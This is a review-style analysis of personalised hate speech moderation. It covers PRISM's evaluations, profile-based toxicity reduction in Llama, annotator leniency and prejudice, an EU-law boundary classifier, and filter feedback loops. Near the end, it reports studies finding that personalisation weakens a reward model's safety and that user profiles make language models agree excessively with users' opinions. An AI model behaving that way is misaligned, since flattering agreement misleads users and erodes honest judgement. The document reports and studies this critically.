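The researchers also compare PRISM with BERTweet, a language model trained on Twitter posts, which they list at 80.5%. That figure comes from *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023), which tested general models on 13 hate speech datasets. That study kept only the Twitter posts from Measuring Hate Speech and gave each post one label derived from all its ratings. BERTweet therefore predicted a collective judgement of each post, while PRISM predicted one person's, so a one-point difference between their scores has no clear meaning.

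The 80.5% was also the lowest of three BERTweet results for this dataset. Antypas and Camacho-Collados obtained it by training on 5,290 posts drawn from all the datasets. BERTweet scored 89.3% when trained on a similar number of posts from Measuring Hate Speech alone, and 87.7% when trained on the full training data. The higher scores don't prove that BERTweet is better than PRISM, because they have the same problem with labels. A fair test would compare BERTweet's predictions with the ratings of the 100 annotators.

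The PRISM paper concludes that people of different ages, genders and races benefited equally, but it contains no table or figures to support this and doesn't report how many individual users gained or lost. It also concludes that profiles which keep updating beat fixed ones in the second experiment, but that experiment was the comparison with BERTweet and three other models, none of which had profiles.

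### A shuffled-profile test

The PRISM researchers didn't shuffle their profiles, but Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond a Global Norm*. Their study is about text generation, where the aim is to make a chatbot's answers suit a user's sensitivity to toxicity. They used an unrelated dataset, also called PRISM, of scores from 0 to 100 that people gave to chatbot responses.

From these scores the researchers calculated each user's sensitivity to six categories, including insult, profanity and threat:

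s = Σ (d × t) / Σ d, where d = 1 − score / 100

Here t is Perspective's score for a response in the category, and the sums run over all the responses the user scored. Responses the user disliked have a high d, so they count more. The researchers then applied seven methods to Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it. To measure error, they compared Perspective's six scores for a generated answer with its scores for the answer the user liked best, and averaged the differences.

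| Method | How it changes the answer | Reduction in error | Match with the user's own profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | Adds a safety instruction and examples to the prompt | 47.4% | Close to chance |
| PCAA | Shifts the model's internal activations | 34.6% | Above chance |
| CGD | Penalises next words that a classifier considers toxic | 33.6% | Above chance |
| CRR-L1 | Picks one of eight answers with a simple distance formula | 31.2% | Above chance |
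| EADS | Steers away from a version of the model prompted to be toxic | 28.9% | Close to chance |
| CRR-M | Picks one of eight answers with a formula that allows for related categories | 28.5% | Above chance |
| PBPO | Has another model rewrite the prompt | 28.4% | Close to chance |

For the last column, the researchers measured how much a method lowered toxicity for each user in each of six categories. They subtracted the average over all users, so that a reduction everyone received wouldn't count, and did the same with the profiles. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each user's two sets of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. They also shuffled the profiles to find the similarity expected by chance.

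URIAL reduced the error most but ranked among the least personal methods, and its design explains much of this. *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction* (Florea, 2026), a thesis by one of the co-authors, reports that every user gets the same safety instruction and only three examples depend on the profile. The method chooses these examples by the user's most sensitive category, so there are at most six versions of the prompt. In Florea's own tests, it reduced the error by 51% with Llama and 31% with another model, Qwen. Neither figure measures how much the safety instruction would have reduced the error without the personal examples.

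Theses by two other co-authors give cosine values for some of the methods. *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (Slanina, 2026) reports a median of 0.51 for CRR-L1 and 0.48 for CRR-M, compared with 0.19 to 0.23 when users had random profiles. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026) reports 0.845 for a version of CGD with users' own profiles and 0.765 with shuffled ones. Coroi didn't subtract the averages first, and toxic prompts tend to involve the same few categories for everyone, so almost any profile matches the reductions fairly well. Only the difference of 0.08 is evidence of personalisation.

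These tests could make a method appear personal even if it ignored profiles. Coroi's shuffle paired the existing answers with other people's profiles instead of generating new answers from those profiles, and users had written the test prompts themselves. Someone who often asks about topics that attract insults would tend to have both a high insult score in their profile and more insults to remove from the answers. The near-chance result for URIAL suggests that this effect is small, since URIAL would have benefited from it too.

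### Does the right profile reduce the error?

A method can follow a profile closely without giving the user a better answer. Slanina tested this by choosing again from the same eight answers with different profiles:

| Profile used to choose the answer | Error with CRR-L1 | Error with CRR-M |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.01432 | 0.01520 |
| A random other user's | 0.01440 | 0.01519 |
| The population average | 0.01353 | 0.01754 |
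| None (random choice) | 0.01892 | 0.01892 |
| None (original answer) | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |

Both methods clearly improved on the original answer, but another user's profile worked as well as the user's own. With CRR-L1, the average profile did better than both. Most of the answers users preferred had low toxicity, so choosing a milder answer for everyone reduces the error.

Slanina argues that average error is too coarse to show a personal effect, and instead counts how often the chosen answer is more toxic than the one the user preferred. The count covers only categories to which the user is more sensitive than the median user. With CRR-L1, this happened in 41.2% of cases with the user's own profile, 42.8% with the population average and 44.5% with a random profile. The difference between users' own profiles and random ones is statistically significant, but the evidence was weaker for CRR-M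 (p = 0.07), and an average error weighted by sensitivity showed no effect. The advantage over the population average is under two percentage points, and the result needs confirmation on new data.

### Uneven results and doubtful profiles

The best method also differed between groups. Diaconescu and colleagues found that URIAL worked well for white and mixed-race users, while CGD greatly reduced the error for Asian and Hispanic users. PBPO increased the error for mixed-race users. EADS worked best for people aged 18 to 24 and over 65, and less well for those aged 55 to 64.

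These differences are uncertain because the samples are small. In Slanina's breakdown of a related experiment, 538 of the 800 results came from white users and only 36 from mixed-race users, and the 800 include repeated runs of the same 200 prompts. One method's average gain was almost three times as large for Hispanic users as for white users, but the 95% confidence interval for Hispanic users included zero.

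The profiles are a deeper problem, because no user stated any sensitivities. If every answer Tara saw had an insult score of 0.6, the formula would give her a sensitivity of 0.6 whether she loved or hated those answers. Slanina found that the profiles mostly reflected how much toxic content people had seen and, to a modest extent, how they reacted to it. Perspective can also give harmless text a high score because it mentions an identity group or uses a dialect. The researchers also used Perspective to measure the error, so they could count a method as successful for avoiding such language even if the user did not object to it.

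People in the PRISM dataset mainly judged how helpful an answer was. Coroi found that the answers they accepted and rejected typically differed in toxicity by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and often in different directions for different categories. Coroi also trained a classifier to predict how strongly to steer each answer. It was right every time on its training data but only 51% to 63% of the time for users it hadn't seen.

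## When the model learns a user's tolerance for hate speech

A personalised model can be accurate for a user because it has learned to let hate speech through. If someone rates a demeaning joke about Muslims as harmless, a model that predicts "harmless" for that person is correct by every measure used so far. Whether that is a success depends on why the person gave that rating, which can't be determined from the rating alone.

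### Three reasons for the same rating

A person's "individual bias" can mean idiosyncrasy, leniency or prejudice. An idiosyncratic annotator departs from the majority on particular comments, in no consistent direction. A lenient annotator has a high threshold for calling anything toxic, whoever the target is. A prejudiced annotator applies different standards to different groups. Anna, Ben and Carl, three invented annotators, show the difference:

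| Comment | Most readers | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demeaning joke about Muslims | Toxic | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| A demeaning joke about Christians | Toxic | Toxic | Harmless | Toxic |
| A serious claim that Muslims are inferior | Toxic | Toxic | Harmless | Harmless |
| A Muslim holiday greeting | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Toxic |

Anna, Ben and Carl gave the first comment the same rating. Anna just found that joke funny, Ben tolerates everything, and Carl is tolerant only when Muslims are the target. Telling them apart requires several ratings of comments about different groups, and many annotators have rated too few.

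A user who is consistently more tolerant of toxic posts about one group may not be prejudiced against that group. In the *ModelCitizens* data, members of several targeted groups rated posts about their own group as less toxic than outsiders did. A Muslim annotator might therefore be more tolerant of jokes about Muslims than of jokes about Christians.

Psychologists have a standard way to separate leniency from the content of a comment. *Measuring Hate Speech*, the dataset used to test PRISM, comes with a Rasch model, which *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) gives as:

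log (pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Annotators answered ten questions about each comment. The left side is the log of the odds that an annotator gives answer k rather than the next lower one. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on that question, and τₖ is how hard it is to reach answer k. α is the annotator's own contribution, called "severity". The name is confusing. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that annotators with a high severity are less likely to see hate in a comment, so Ben would have a high α.

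The model subtracts the same α from every comment, so it can describe Ben but not Carl, whose tolerance depends on the target. Carl's α could even be close to average. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) deals with this by examining texts about each social group separately. It compares an annotator's tendency to find hate in texts that mention a group with the annotator's stereotypes about that group.

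HuBi-Formula can reproduce Ben's leniency but would not accurately capture Carl's double standard of minding insults to Christians but not to Muslims. A model that uses a learned user vector or a rating history can store that double standard, because the flexibility that helps it learn Tara's tastes also lets it learn Carl's.

### Evidence that ratings carry prejudice

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured annotators' beliefs as well as their ratings. In one study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords but no slurs. Participants also completed several questionnaires, including one on racist beliefs that covered denial of racial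 inequality and resentment towards minorities.

People who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57), but rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (r = 0.09). If they were simply more lenient, they would have rated both kinds of post lower.

However, the association with dialect explains less than 1% of the variation. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found no significant link between racist beliefs and rating these posts as racist, and the link with rating them as offensive just missed significance. Harmless posts are also a poor test of leniency, because they leave a lenient person little room to give an unusually low rating. Swearing is a better test. People with more traditional values rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.21) but swearing as more offensive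 (r = 0.25), so no single scale from strict to lenient can describe them.

The strong result for anti-Black posts is partly due to the choice of posts. One of the five claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, which is close to a belief the questionnaire measures, and someone who holds that belief is unlikely to call the post racist. This overlap weakens the study as an explanation of why people hold such views, but the study still shows that a model trained on people's ratings can learn their prejudices.

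A demographic profile could easily miss a user's prejudice. Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English. Past ratings predict individuals better than demographics do, and for the same reason they are more likely to reflect an individual's prejudice.

### What a personalised model predicts for lenient annotators

Moscato and colleagues tested whether personalisation leads a model to accept hate speech that the law prohibits. They used 93,153 comments from the Kumar data, rated by 15,563 annotators. They counted any rating above "not at all toxic" as hateful, which made about 47% of the ratings hateful.

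The researchers trained two models on the same comments. The majority model learned one label per comment. The personalised model used the SepHeads design, with a head for each of 2,883 annotators. Annotators needed at least 35 training ratings to be included, except for 155 lenient annotators, who needed only 12.

The paper calls these 155 people "extreme annotators", meaning that on more than half of all the comments they rated, they chose "not hateful" when the most common answer was "hateful". It puts them at around 4% of all annotators, but 155 is 1% of the 15,563 annotators and 5.4% of the 2,883 with their own heads.

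The researchers first compared predictions with annotators' own ratings of new comments. They then ran both models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). Of these, 2,563 are hateful, including threats and dehumanising remarks. The other 1,165 look similar but aren't hateful, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. The personalised model made a separate prediction for each annotator on every sentence.

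| Test | Majority model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on all annotators' own ratings | 0.690 | 0.746 |
| Macro F1 on lenient annotators' own ratings | 0.544 | 0.673 |
| Recall of what lenient annotators called hateful | 0.866 | 0.441 |
| Recall of hate in HateCheck, all annotators | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Recall of hate in HateCheck, lenient annotators | 0.941 | 0.418 |

Personalisation made the predictions more accurate, more so for lenient annotators. But the model heads that predicted lenient annotators' labels missed about 1,490 of the 2,563 hateful sentences on average, while the majority model missed about 150. For 62% of lenient annotators, the personalised model never predicted "hateful" for any of their own test comments. It also missed kinds of hate that the majority model always caught, including threats.

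The problem extends beyond a small group of outlying annotators. Recall also fell for the others, from 0.941 to 0.866, so their heads missed more than twice as many hateful sentences as the majority model did.

The majority model had high recall, but its recall and macro F1 of 0.613 together imply that it also flagged about 840 (72%) of the 1,165 non-hateful sentences. Some of these aren't really mistakes, because the model had learned to detect toxicity, and HateCheck labels "You make me sick" as non-hateful when it doesn't target a group. Still, a model that flags this many non-hateful sentences will catch most of the hateful ones too.

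### Are these people tolerant of hate?

Moscato and colleagues illustrate the danger with neo-Nazis, whose personalised models might treat Holocaust denial as harmless. The 155 annotators seem much more ordinary. Judging by the model's scores, they still called about 21% of their test comments at least slightly toxic, though this is less than half the average.

Their selection also depended partly on which comments they happened to receive. Someone who called every comment harmless would qualify only if the majority label was hateful for more than half of their comments. About 47% of ratings were hateful, so many such people would narrowly miss the cut-off.

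None of the annotators rated the HateCheck sentences. The recall of 0.418 reflects the model's predictions of how they would rate threats and dehumanisation, based on their ratings of comments that were often much milder. Suppose Tara has rated a dozen insults as harmless. A head trained on those ratings may learn to label nearly everything harmless, including a death threat that Tara would find appalling.

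The model appears to have overshot in this way. It missed 56% of the comments that the lenient annotators considered hateful, and it predicted "hateful" only about 86 times for every 100 times they chose it. Some of them gave so few ratings that the model's heads for them may have been able to learn only a general shift towards "harmless". The small number of ratings also makes it less striking that 62% never received a "hateful" prediction, since a person with few ratings might have only a handful of test comments, with perhaps one that they considered hateful.

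The experiment therefore shows that a personalised model can let clear hate through for a lenient user, but not that the user wanted this. The difference matters when a platform chooses a remedy. Asking Tara to rate a few threats would correct the model's mistaken prediction about her, while asking Ben to do the same would only confirm a correct one.

### How the boundary classifier works

Moscato and colleagues propose a second, non-personalised model as a safeguard. This boundary classifier is a language model with a written policy based on EU law. For each comment and user, the system works as follows:

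1. The personalised model predicts "hateful" or "not hateful" for that user.
2. The boundary classifier reads the comment and the policy, without the user's profile. It answers whether the comment violates the policy and gives its confidence from 0 to 100.
3. If the personalised model predicted "not hateful", the boundary classifier found a violation, and its confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the system changes the prediction to "hateful".
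4. In all other cases the personalised prediction stands.

The override works in one direction only, so the boundary classifier can't make a user see something their own filter would hide. Suppose the classifier is 90% confident that a comment is illegal, but Ben's model predicts "not hateful". The system marks the comment as hateful for Ben if the threshold is 85%, but not if it is 95%.

The researchers measured "user welfare" as the match between the final predictions and each annotator's own ratings. These are the results on the Kumar comments:

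| Threshold | Annotators with an override | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 85 | 33.0% | 17.3% | 15.6% |

At a threshold of 85, F1 rose by a median of 0.10 for those who were better off and fell by a median of 0.07 for those who were worse off. Average macro F1 changed by less than one percentage point at every threshold. On HateCheck, the safeguard raised the lenient annotators' macro F1 by more than 30 points.

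The small net gain in welfare may be due to chance. If the percentages refer to the 2,883 annotators with their own heads, about 500 people gained at a threshold of 85 and about 450 lost. A gap of 50 between groups this size wouldn't be unusual even if an override were as likely to hurt as to help. With an average of 12 test comments per person, a single override can also change someone's score a lot. It is safer to conclude that the overrides did little harm on average, though roughly one in six people got worse predictions.

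The model predicted lenient annotators' own ratings slightly less well than before, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.083). The researchers consider such a loss desirable because the boundary is meant to affect these users. That is reasonable when the comment is illegal, but when the classifier wrongly places a lawful comment over the boundary, a lenient user loses a comment they were willing to read.

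The boundary classifier ignores the profile, so any comment it flags above the threshold is labelled "hateful" for every user. A platform could get the same result by checking comments before the personal filter runs and removing the illegal ones for everyone. This would fit the law better, because whether a comment is illegal doesn't depend on who reads it. Gârbacea similarly proposes personalising language models in general within universal safety limits.

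### Whether the experiment tests the law

The 30-point gain on HateCheck was almost inevitable, because the overrides replaced weak predictions with those of a boundary classifier that had already found 99.6% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck. Moscato and colleagues had validated the classifier on that dataset and compared versions of its instructions on the same sentences. They acknowledge that more overrides mean better performance in this set-up. The result confirms that the override mechanism works, but a test of the safeguard needs comments that were not used to design it, labelled by lawyers.

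HateCheck doesn't have such labels. Röttger and colleagues defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. They drew their list of groups partly from British and American equality laws, which prohibit discrimination and aren't criminal laws on speech. They also warn that a good score shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses.

The EU's criminal standard is narrower. *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. It also covers denial of genocide in some circumstances. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) turned the part on incitement into two questions: whether a post targets a protected group and whether it incites hatred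 or violence. They used German case law to interpret "inciting", which means more than expressing contempt. HateCheck's hateful sentences include statements such as "I hate [group]" and a remark about preferring death to dating a member of the group. It is doubtful that all of these amount to incitement.

The groups in HateCheck also differ from those in the Framework Decision. HateCheck has 421 template sentences for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, disabled people, Black people, Muslims and immigrants. The Framework Decision's list doesn't include sex, gender identity, sexual orientation or disability, so it doesn't cover the first four groups, which account for 57% of these sentences. Immigrants may not be covered either, because Zufall and colleagues conclude that references to "foreigners" or "refugees" in general are too broad. Only Black people and Muslims are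 clearly covered.

Moscato and colleagues nevertheless describe all the hate in HateCheck as targeting groups that EU law protects. They resolve the conflict in their instructions to the boundary classifier by adding gender, sexual orientation, age and disability to the list, based on a 2024 directive on violence against women and the broader laws of some member states. The combined policy goes beyond the minimum that applies throughout the EU, though a platform may have good reasons to protect all these groups.

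The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms that the researchers chose as their legal standard, also doesn't define hate speech. *Illegal content*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the Act leaves other laws to determine what is illegal. The European Commission's (2025) voluntary code of conduct on online hate speech likewise covers whatever national laws define as hate speech. These laws differ. Germany also protects "sections of the population", which can include refugees, while the Framework Decision lets states choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the Act doesn't settle which country's law a platform should apply. A boundary classifier would therefore need different policies for different countries, and a rule for choosing between them.

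Illegal hate speech also seems to be much rarer than the boundary classifier's answers suggest. Zufall and colleagues had two trained laypeople apply their questions to 425 German tweets that an earlier project had labelled as abuse or insults. Fewer than 1% were punishable under EU law. Even among 157 posts that volunteers had written as examples of incitement, only 13.5% were punishable, partly because some targets weren't protected groups. The boundary classifier's scores on the Kumar comments imply that, without a threshold, it classed about 17% of them as violations. The Kumar data include posts from 4chan and may contain more illegal hate than the German tweets, but a gap this large suggests that the classifier was detecting hatefulness more broadly.

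A small experiment in the appendix supports the same conclusion. When Moscato and colleagues removed the policy and told the classifier only to recall the EU's definition, it found the same share of hateful sentences and macro F1 fell only from 0.936 to 0.927, so the legal text had made almost no difference. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) similarly found that language models often failed to use the laws supplied to them and relied on what they had learned in pretraining. According to *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), systems still only partly capture each country's legal thresholds.

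A stronger model might apply the policy more closely. The boundary classifier is GPT-4o-mini according to the paper's main text and o4-mini according to its appendix, both small models that OpenAI has since surpassed. But HateCheck couldn't be used to measure much improvement, because the older model already found nearly all the hate in it. The confidence scores also need a legal test. The researchers found lower confidence on comments where annotators disagreed more, so the scores are a useful sign of controversy, but this doesn't show that comments flagged with 90% confidence are illegal 90% of the time.

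### Whose bias, and who is harmed

Defenders of personalisation can reply that a general model is also biased and applies its biases to everyone. When Carl's rating counts towards a majority label, his prejudice influences what Muslims see as well as what he sees. A personalised model at least limits that influence to his own feed.

Older general models give this reply some support. In a test from December 2020, Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective passed only 28% of harmless sentences in which people reclaimed a slur for their own group, and 16% of sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. A model that makes these mistakes silences the targets of hate speech. Another model, trained on a widely used Twitter dataset, correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women, compared with around 70% for each of the other groups.

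Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated better with the racism ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs (r = 0.29) than with those of people who scored low (r = 0.17), though the difference just missed statistical significance. A correlation measures how similarly the model and the annotators order the posts, so it doesn't prove that Perspective's scores were as lenient as the high-scoring group's ratings.

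Newer general models weaken the reply because they can repair some of the harm that personalisation is meant to repair, for every user and without a profile. The boundary classifier is one such model. Its instructions explicitly permitted reclaimed slurs and counter speech, and its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of HateCheck's harmless sentences, compared with 52% for Perspective.

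Personal control still has value for people who are often targets of hate speech. *Take the Power Back* (2026) examines what activists targeted by hate speech want from personal moderation on Instagram. It describes how hate speech can deter people from joining public debate or disclosing parts of their identity, and how platform-wide detection often lacks the context to judge posts by marginalised users. A stricter personal filter would spare these users some of the abuse without removing their own posts.

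But it would not stop other people from reading hate speech about them. This is the main problem with confining Carl's prejudice to his own feed. If a post urges violence against Muslims, the danger is that a receptive reader might act on it, and a filter that matches each reader's tolerance shows the post to the readers most likely to be receptive. Hiding the post from Muslim users does not make them safer. Two reasons for restricting hate speech apply whether or not the reader minds it. The Council of the European Union describes racism as a threat to the groups it targets, and Zufall and colleagues explain the ban on incitement as a way to protect minorities' dignity as equal members of society.

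The "user welfare" measure leaves these people out because it counts only whether the predictions match the reader's own judgements. None of these experiments observed what lenient users did after reading hate speech, so it is unknown how much these people lose. The argument is strongest for threats and incitement, where the harm can reach people who never see the post. It is much weaker for a comment such as "Only an idiot would believe this", and for swearing or dialect, where a general model's mistakes are often the greater harm.

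### Personalisation and safety in language models

Related experiments on chatbots suggest that personalisation can weaken safety even when no user has asked for anything unsafe. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, studied reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can train chatbots towards preferred ones. The researchers took a reward model that already favoured safe and well-reasoned answers, trained separate versions on individual users' preferences, and tested these versions on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons between better and worse answers.

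Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, a decline the study calls a "personalization tax". It appeared on two datasets with simulated users. On the third, where five people had compared summaries of Reddit posts, safety and reasoning hardly changed. These people mostly agreed with one another, so there was little to personalise. The decline may occur with people who disagree more, but the study has no human data showing this.

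The simulated users in one of the two datasets differed only in the expertise, level of detail and style they preferred. Learning to favour a friendly tone shouldn't make a model less safe, so the decline in safety on this dataset can't come from learning a user's tolerance for harm, as it might with Ben. More likely, further training on a narrow task damaged what the model had learned before. Training on a group's pooled preferences could do the same, and comparing a personalised model with the model before that training doesn't separate this damage from the effect of learning a user's tolerance.

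The study also supports the case for personalisation. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences failed to capture that user's choices, but a model trained for that user alone succeeded. The same method cannot distinguish a member of a targeted group whom the majority overrules from someone whom the majority overrules for good reason, so it would serve both.

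Adding a profile to a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't cause this kind of forgetting, but it has other drawbacks. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that user profiles and stored memories made them agree excessively with users' opinions and narrowed the range of their answers. Its measure of excessive agreement worsened by 61.7% on average. The tests covered chatbot answers, not moderation decisions, but they suggest that a developer who puts Carl's profile into a prompt should check whether the model's judgement of a comment shifts further towards Carl's views than his ratings justify.

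## Whether feedback makes a user's bias stronger over time

A model can learn a user's leniency or prejudice in a single round of training. Critics of personalisation also worry that the bias will grow while the model is in use, because the model influences the ratings it will learn from next. The argument has four premises:

1. The model fits the user's past ratings.
2. Its predictions decide what the user sees.
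3. What the user sees shapes the user's later ratings.
4. The developer refits the model to those later ratings.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, since rating histories improve predictions even for unseen users. Whether premises 2 and 4 hold depends on the design. A filter that hides posts controls what the user sees far more than one that blurs them and lets the user click through. PRISM adjusts its thresholds after every comment, whereas a threshold that the user sets once by hand does not change in response to later ratings.

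Premise 3 is the weak point, and it combines two effects. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) uses "filter bubble" to mean a system narrowing what people see, and "echo chamber" to mean repeated exposure changing their interests. A filter bubble can distort a user's ratings even if the user never changes, because people can rate only what they see, whereas an echo chamber requires the user's standards to change.

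### How PRISM updates a threshold

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* gives PRISM's update rule. For each category, t is the user's threshold and s is the severity that the system gave the comment:

- If the user flags the comment and s is below t, the threshold falls to (1 − α)t + αs.
- If the user doesn't flag it and s is more than 0.1 above t, the threshold rises to (1 − α)t + αs.
- In all other cases the threshold stays the same.

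The learning rate α controls the size of each step. It equals 0.1 + 0.2(1 − κ), where κ is the profile's confidence value (0.01 per rated item, up to 1).

At Sofia's 20th rating, κ is 0.2 and α is 0.26. If her threshold for insults is 0.50 and she flags a comment with a severity of 0.30, the new threshold is 0.74 × 0.50 + 0.26 × 0.30 = 0.448. Two more flags at the same severity would lower it to about 0.38. From the 100th rating onwards, α stays at 0.1, so the first flag would lower the threshold only to 0.48.

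If Sofia really does mind comments that score 0.30, the rule is working as intended. The threshold moves toward her standard, so she has fewer and fewer comments to flag.

### Why a strict filter may stay strict

Now suppose Sofia flagged the comment by mistake and is happy to read anything up to 0.50. The filter starts hiding comments between 0.448 and 0.50, so she never sees them and can't show that she would have accepted them.

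If PRISM had only one category, its threshold could never rise, because the filter would show only comments at or below the threshold, and only an unflagged comment well above it can raise it. Every mistaken flag on a mild comment would therefore make the filter permanently stricter. Such mistakes are probably common, given that annotators in the self-agreement experiments contradicted about a quarter of their own earlier labels. This drift comes from inconsistency, so it would affect even users with no particular bias.

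With ten categories, a threshold can recover, because PRISM hides comments based on one combined score. A comment with an insult severity of 0.80 might still be shown because it scores low on violence and dehumanisation. If Sofia doesn't flag it, her insult threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.578. But she may have scrolled past without reading it, or not bothered to report it, and PRISM treats either case as tolerance. It also counts every comment shown as a rated item, so scrolling past 100 comments without flagging any would give a user's profile full confidence.

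An overly lenient filter should be easier to correct because the user sees its mistakes, but PRISM's rule makes this harder than necessary. If Sofia flags the comment with an insult severity of 0.80, her insult threshold stays at 0.50, because a flag lowers a threshold only when the severity is below it. The flag instead lowers her thresholds in categories where the comment was mild, which makes the filter stricter there. For example, if the comment scored 0.05 for violence and her violence threshold was 0.50, that threshold falls to 0.383.

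The category weights, which are standard deviations of the severity scores a user has seen, create another feedback loop that may work in the opposite direction. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29. If the filter shows only the lower half, the standard deviation falls to 0.14, and PRISM describes any weight below 0.2 as "negligible" to the language models that assess comments. Hiding the worst insults could therefore make the system treat insults as unimportant to Sofia. The formulas alone aren't enough to determine which effect would be stronger.

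None of the published experiments tested this feedback loop. The annotators had already labelled every comment, including those the filter would have hidden, so PRISM's accuracy scores don't reflect the feedback that would be missing in real use. The learning experiment also stopped at 22 ratings per person, and the researchers list long-term behaviour as a priority for future work. *Take the Power Back* recommends a "review" folder where users can check what the filter has hidden. This would be a partial remedy, but only if users opened the folder and the system learned from their corrections.

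### Whether exposure changes people's standards

A strict filter could also change how its user judges the comments that remain. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to decide whether dots were blue, faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. When the researchers showed fewer clear cases, participants widened the category. They began to call purple dots blue and neutral faces threatening, and they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals. In the dot experiments, paying participants to be consistent didn't stop this, and making blue dots more common led them to narrow the category.

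If the same happened with insults, a strict filter would make mild remarks seem harsher to Sofia. She would flag more of them, and her threshold would fall again. A lenient filter could have the opposite effect on Ben. But none of these experiments used hateful comments, and *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* notes that other findings suggest the effect depends on social context. It also reports that a standard AI model for sequential learning did the opposite of people, favouring whichever category had become more common. A moderation model with that tendency would become more lenient as toxic comments grew rare in its training data, which might offset some of the user's growing strictness.

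Munzert and colleagues asked participants to judge eight invented hateful posts in a row. Participants rated the later posts as less hateful than the first but were more inclined to delete them. A model trained on the hatefulness ratings would treat the person as increasingly tolerant, while one trained on the deletion decisions would treat them as increasingly intolerant. The effects were small, and a few minutes of acting as a moderator can't show a lasting change.

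The survey by Kumar and colleagues covers longer experience but can't establish cause. People who had witnessed toxic content online were less likely to call new comments toxic, which the researchers interpret as possible desensitisation. Another possible explanation is that tolerant people spend more time in hostile places online. Participants also reported their experience after rating the comments, so the ratings may have influenced their answers.

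Two field experiments changed what people saw on real platforms. In one, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from some of their 742 participants for six weeks. Those participants' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Seeing fewer toxic posts clearly affected their behaviour, but perhaps only because they had fewer hostile posts to answer. The experiment didn't measure whether they judged toxicity differently.

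*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) found much less influence. A video platform in India, similar to TikTok, gave 2 million users randomly chosen posts while 6 million kept their personalised feeds. The random feed reduced views of toxic posts about minorities by 27% on average, and by 49% among the people who had previously seen the most. Personalisation had therefore been concentrating these posts on users who already watched them, as premises 1 and 2 predict. But users with the random feed shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Kalra estimates that a 1% fall in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. With the random feed, people who had previously seen little toxic content saw more of it, about 13 posts a month compared with 10, but didn't share more.

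A survey of over 8,000 of the users found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. This is the best evidence against a strong echo chamber effect, although sharing a post and rating its toxicity are different decisions. A further objection to such experiments, from *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), is that people already polarised by a platform may not become more moderate when their exposure falls. Switching personalisation off may then have no effect even if switching it on once did.

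### Whether filters hide opposing views

Moderation could also strengthen a user's bias by removing people who disagree. Gürkan, Almarzouq and Murugaraj (2023), in *Personalized Content Moderation and Emergent Outcomes*, studied this by simulating filters on about 26,400 comments from 100 Reddit threads, half about mental health and half about politics. They removed every comment whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.01 to 0.99 to represent users with different sensitivities. The simulated users don't write, react or leave, and the threads don't develop over time.

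The researchers' main concern is "asymmetric information loss", in which people with different filters read different versions of the same discussion. In their example, someone insults vaccinated people and links to some studies, a second person agrees, and a third complains about low-quality studies. If a filter hides the first comment, the reader sees the agreement and the complaint but not the comment they respond to. The researchers measured the loss by comparing numerical representations of the full and filtered threads. Stricter thresholds caused larger losses, and the loss was greatest in the mental health forum.

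To estimate polarisation, the researchers compared the 100 most frequent words before and after filtering. They divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one, so if 80 words stayed on the list, the overlap would be 80/120 = 0.67. The overlap changed substantially only at thresholds below about 0.1, less than half the average comment's score in either forum.

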